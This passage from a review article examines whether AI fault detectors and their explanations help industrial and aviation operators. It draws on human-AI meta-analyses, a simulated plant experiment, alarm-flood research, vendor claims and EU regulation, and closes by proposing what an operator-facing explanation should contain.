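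*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly on decisions in which a person made the final choice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

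The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they describe, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent.

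A newer review by the same researchers covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone). The results for explanations were somewhat more favorable than in the earlier review, as people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The agents may also have made errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

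The 2024 review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In a plant, the obvious division is for software to watch 52 readings all day, which a person can't do well, and for the operator to measure the temperature of the incoming cooling water, which no sensor in the Tennessee Eastman plant does. In most of the review's experiments, however, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, as Kim's language models did when they performed worse than the specialist model.

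These averages come from many kinds of work, and the results vary widely, but they do show that a study of operators should report how the detector performs alone. A study that only compares operators with and without an explained detector can't show whether the operators added anything to the diagnosis.

### Root causes on a control-room screen

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues studied a task closer to an operator's job. Forty-seven people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. Everyone had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a suggestion box that showed the root cause of a predicted failure before the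 alarm went off, listed the steps to take, and could recommend an exact setting.

The group with suggestions responded faster and had fewer alarms. In another analysis of the experiment, by some of the same researchers, participants with suggestions took an average of 107 seconds to switch the nitrogen valve to manual control during the tank fault, compared with 276 seconds for those without.

Yet the final state of the plant was nearly the same in both groups. The participants with suggestions also showed less awareness of what was happening when the researchers questioned them during the run. They may have followed the instructions without working out the reasons for them. This would matter most when the suggestions stop or are wrong, because the operator then has to take over with a poorer understanding of the plant's condition. The experiment is inconclusive about which group performed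 better overall, because the results of the two analyses differ.

The study also can't show whether naming the root cause helped, because the suggestion box combined a cause, a procedure and a setting, and no group received the procedure and setting without the cause. The researchers treated the suggested settings as optimal, so they did not measure how people respond to bad advice. The causes came from a probabilistic model that engineers had built partly from the plant's physical equations. A deep classifier with a SHAP list would have given the participants much less useful information.

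Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to choose the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear power plant. The software reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent. Advance warning alone seems to help less. In another experiment, a display that predicted critical alarms before they went off helped people reach a diagnosis sooner but did not make them better at identifying the root cause.

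### Alarm floods

Operators often have to read an explanation while other alarms are going off. A common industry threshold for an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. A single fault can cause a flood because the disturbance spreads through pipes and control loops, and each affected reading may have its own alarm. *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* (2022) attributes frequent floods to poor alarm management and says they can overwhelm operators within minutes.

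In the hardest scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, a temperature controller failed in the heat-recovery section. Adjusting the cooling water by hand did not fix this, and a supervisor had to send someone into the plant. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating as further alarms arrived. Abbas and colleagues found that even with suggestions, people struggled to recover the plant and follow the recommended settings precisely. The suggestions no longer made a statistically significant difference to reaction times.

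Explaining each alarm separately would make an alarm flood worse. If 20 alarms go off and the software suggests three possible causes for each, the operator has 60 hypotheses to consider, which would take an hour at one minute per check.

If all 20 alarms come from warm cooling water, one explanation could cover them. But grouping them requires information about which alarms each disturbance causes, and a classifier trained only to output a fault name doesn't provide it. Grouping is also risky, because if two faults occur together and the software puts all the alarms under one of them, the operator may never look for the other.

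*Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* proposes tracking where operators look and automatically acknowledging the alarms they were already expecting, so that these interrupt them less. An experiment with 24 people compared this method with other alarm designs. It might make a flood of alarms more bearable, but the operator would still have to work out where the fault began.

### What companies report

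There is less evidence from working systems, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. In aircraft maintenance, the main complaint is false alerts. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) describes maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 monitored parts are faulty, and the system catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy parts, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 alerts are then correct. After six false alerts in a row, a technician has good reason to doubt the seventh, even if the software explains it well. The Siemens experiment avoided this problem because 14 per cent of its boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see.

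Boeing says it has changed the logic and frequency of alerts in its aircraft health monitoring service to reduce clutter and suit customers' preferences. A company can always reduce the number of alerts by accepting more missed faults, so to judge the change, an airline would need to know how many faults the system missed before and after it. Boeing also describes removing suspect parts early and taking them apart. This is a good way to check a diagnosis, and the share of those parts that proved to be damaged would be more informative than a statement about trust.

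Lufthansa Technik, a maintenance company, has a tool for examining recurring aircraft faults. Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar's First AI Tool* reports that more than 20 airlines have it. The company's product lead says that feedback has been positive and that the tool significantly reduces the workload of maintenance control staff. The article doesn't compare these airlines with similar ones that don't use the tool, or with the same airlines before they had it. It also doesn't report whether the faults stopped recurring. The company expects a future version to generate troubleshooting recommendations, so at the time of the article technicians still had to decide on the repair.

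Suppliers of plant control systems make similar claims for attribution. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, a 2025 paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, Avanashilingam and Velayudhan say that SHAP lets operators trace a model's reasoning. The improvement they report is in classification accuracy, which rose for 35 per cent of the fault classes after they separated slow trends from faster oscillations in the readings. The classifier was a set of decision trees, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that operators can follow the explanations. Testing that would require operators to diagnose the same faults with and without the SHAP scores.

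Pham's small test on an internet provider's failures, whose causes engineers had confirmed, is more convincing than any of these company statements. But Pham ran the root-cause methods after the failures, so nobody knows whether their rankings would have helped the engineers restore service sooner.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a fault detector to name a root cause. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to be designed so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. These duties can apply to an AI safety component, roughly a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as the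 supply of water, gas and electricity, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A detector that only advises a maintenance team may fall outside both groups. In aviation, guidance from the EU's safety agency, EASA, distinguishes the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that people need while using a system. A SHAP chart may work well for developers and investigators but be of little use to a pilot or technician who has only a minute to decide.

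### What to show an operator

These studies suggest what an explanation should contain for an operator to act on it. The table gives an example for warm cooling water in the Tennessee Eastman plant, using invented times and case counts.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | The reactor's cooling circuit, including the water supply, which has no thermometer |
| Timing | The cooling valve began to open further at 14:10, and the alarm went off at 14:34 |
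| Evidence to check | The valve is at 45 per cent instead of the usual 41, although the reactor is at its normal temperature |
| Confidence | Of 20 similar alarms, 13 were due to warm water, four to a sticking valve and three to other causes |
| Next test | Measure the water temperature at the inlet, and if it is normal, test whether the valve moves freely |

Like the heatmap for the factory workers, the location and the evidence give the operator somewhere to look and something to confirm. The evidence also has to help the operator tell the possible causes apart. A high valve reading alone can't do this, so the explanation needs a further test. Maged and colleagues give a similar example from a machine tool. An explanation of the alarm may point to a high temperature, but the technician still has to find out whether the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle is responsible.

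Knowing when a fault began helps operators find its cause, because the symptoms spread. Fung and colleagues found that attribution worked well for tracing tampered devices only on readings from the start of the disturbance. An operator who knows that the valve began to move at 14:10 can also check what else happened then, such as a change at the cooling tower that may not appear in the sensor data.

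The confidence figure should be based on past alarms with confirmed causes, because a classifier's own probabilities assign no probability to new faults. The pilot study by Bansal and colleagues suggests that listing the sticking valve beside the warm water may also make the operator less likely to accept the leading answer too quickly. But few plants have 20 confirmed cases of the same fault. When there are only two or three, the software should show the number of cases instead of a percentage.

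All of this is too much to read during an alarm flood. The location and the next test could fit on one line, with the rest available on request. But a shorter message also makes it easier for operators to follow an instruction without understanding it, which may have happened in the formaldehyde experiment. Researchers could measure this trade-off by giving operators both short and full versions, making some diagnoses wrong on purpose, and recording how many faults they repair and how long they take.
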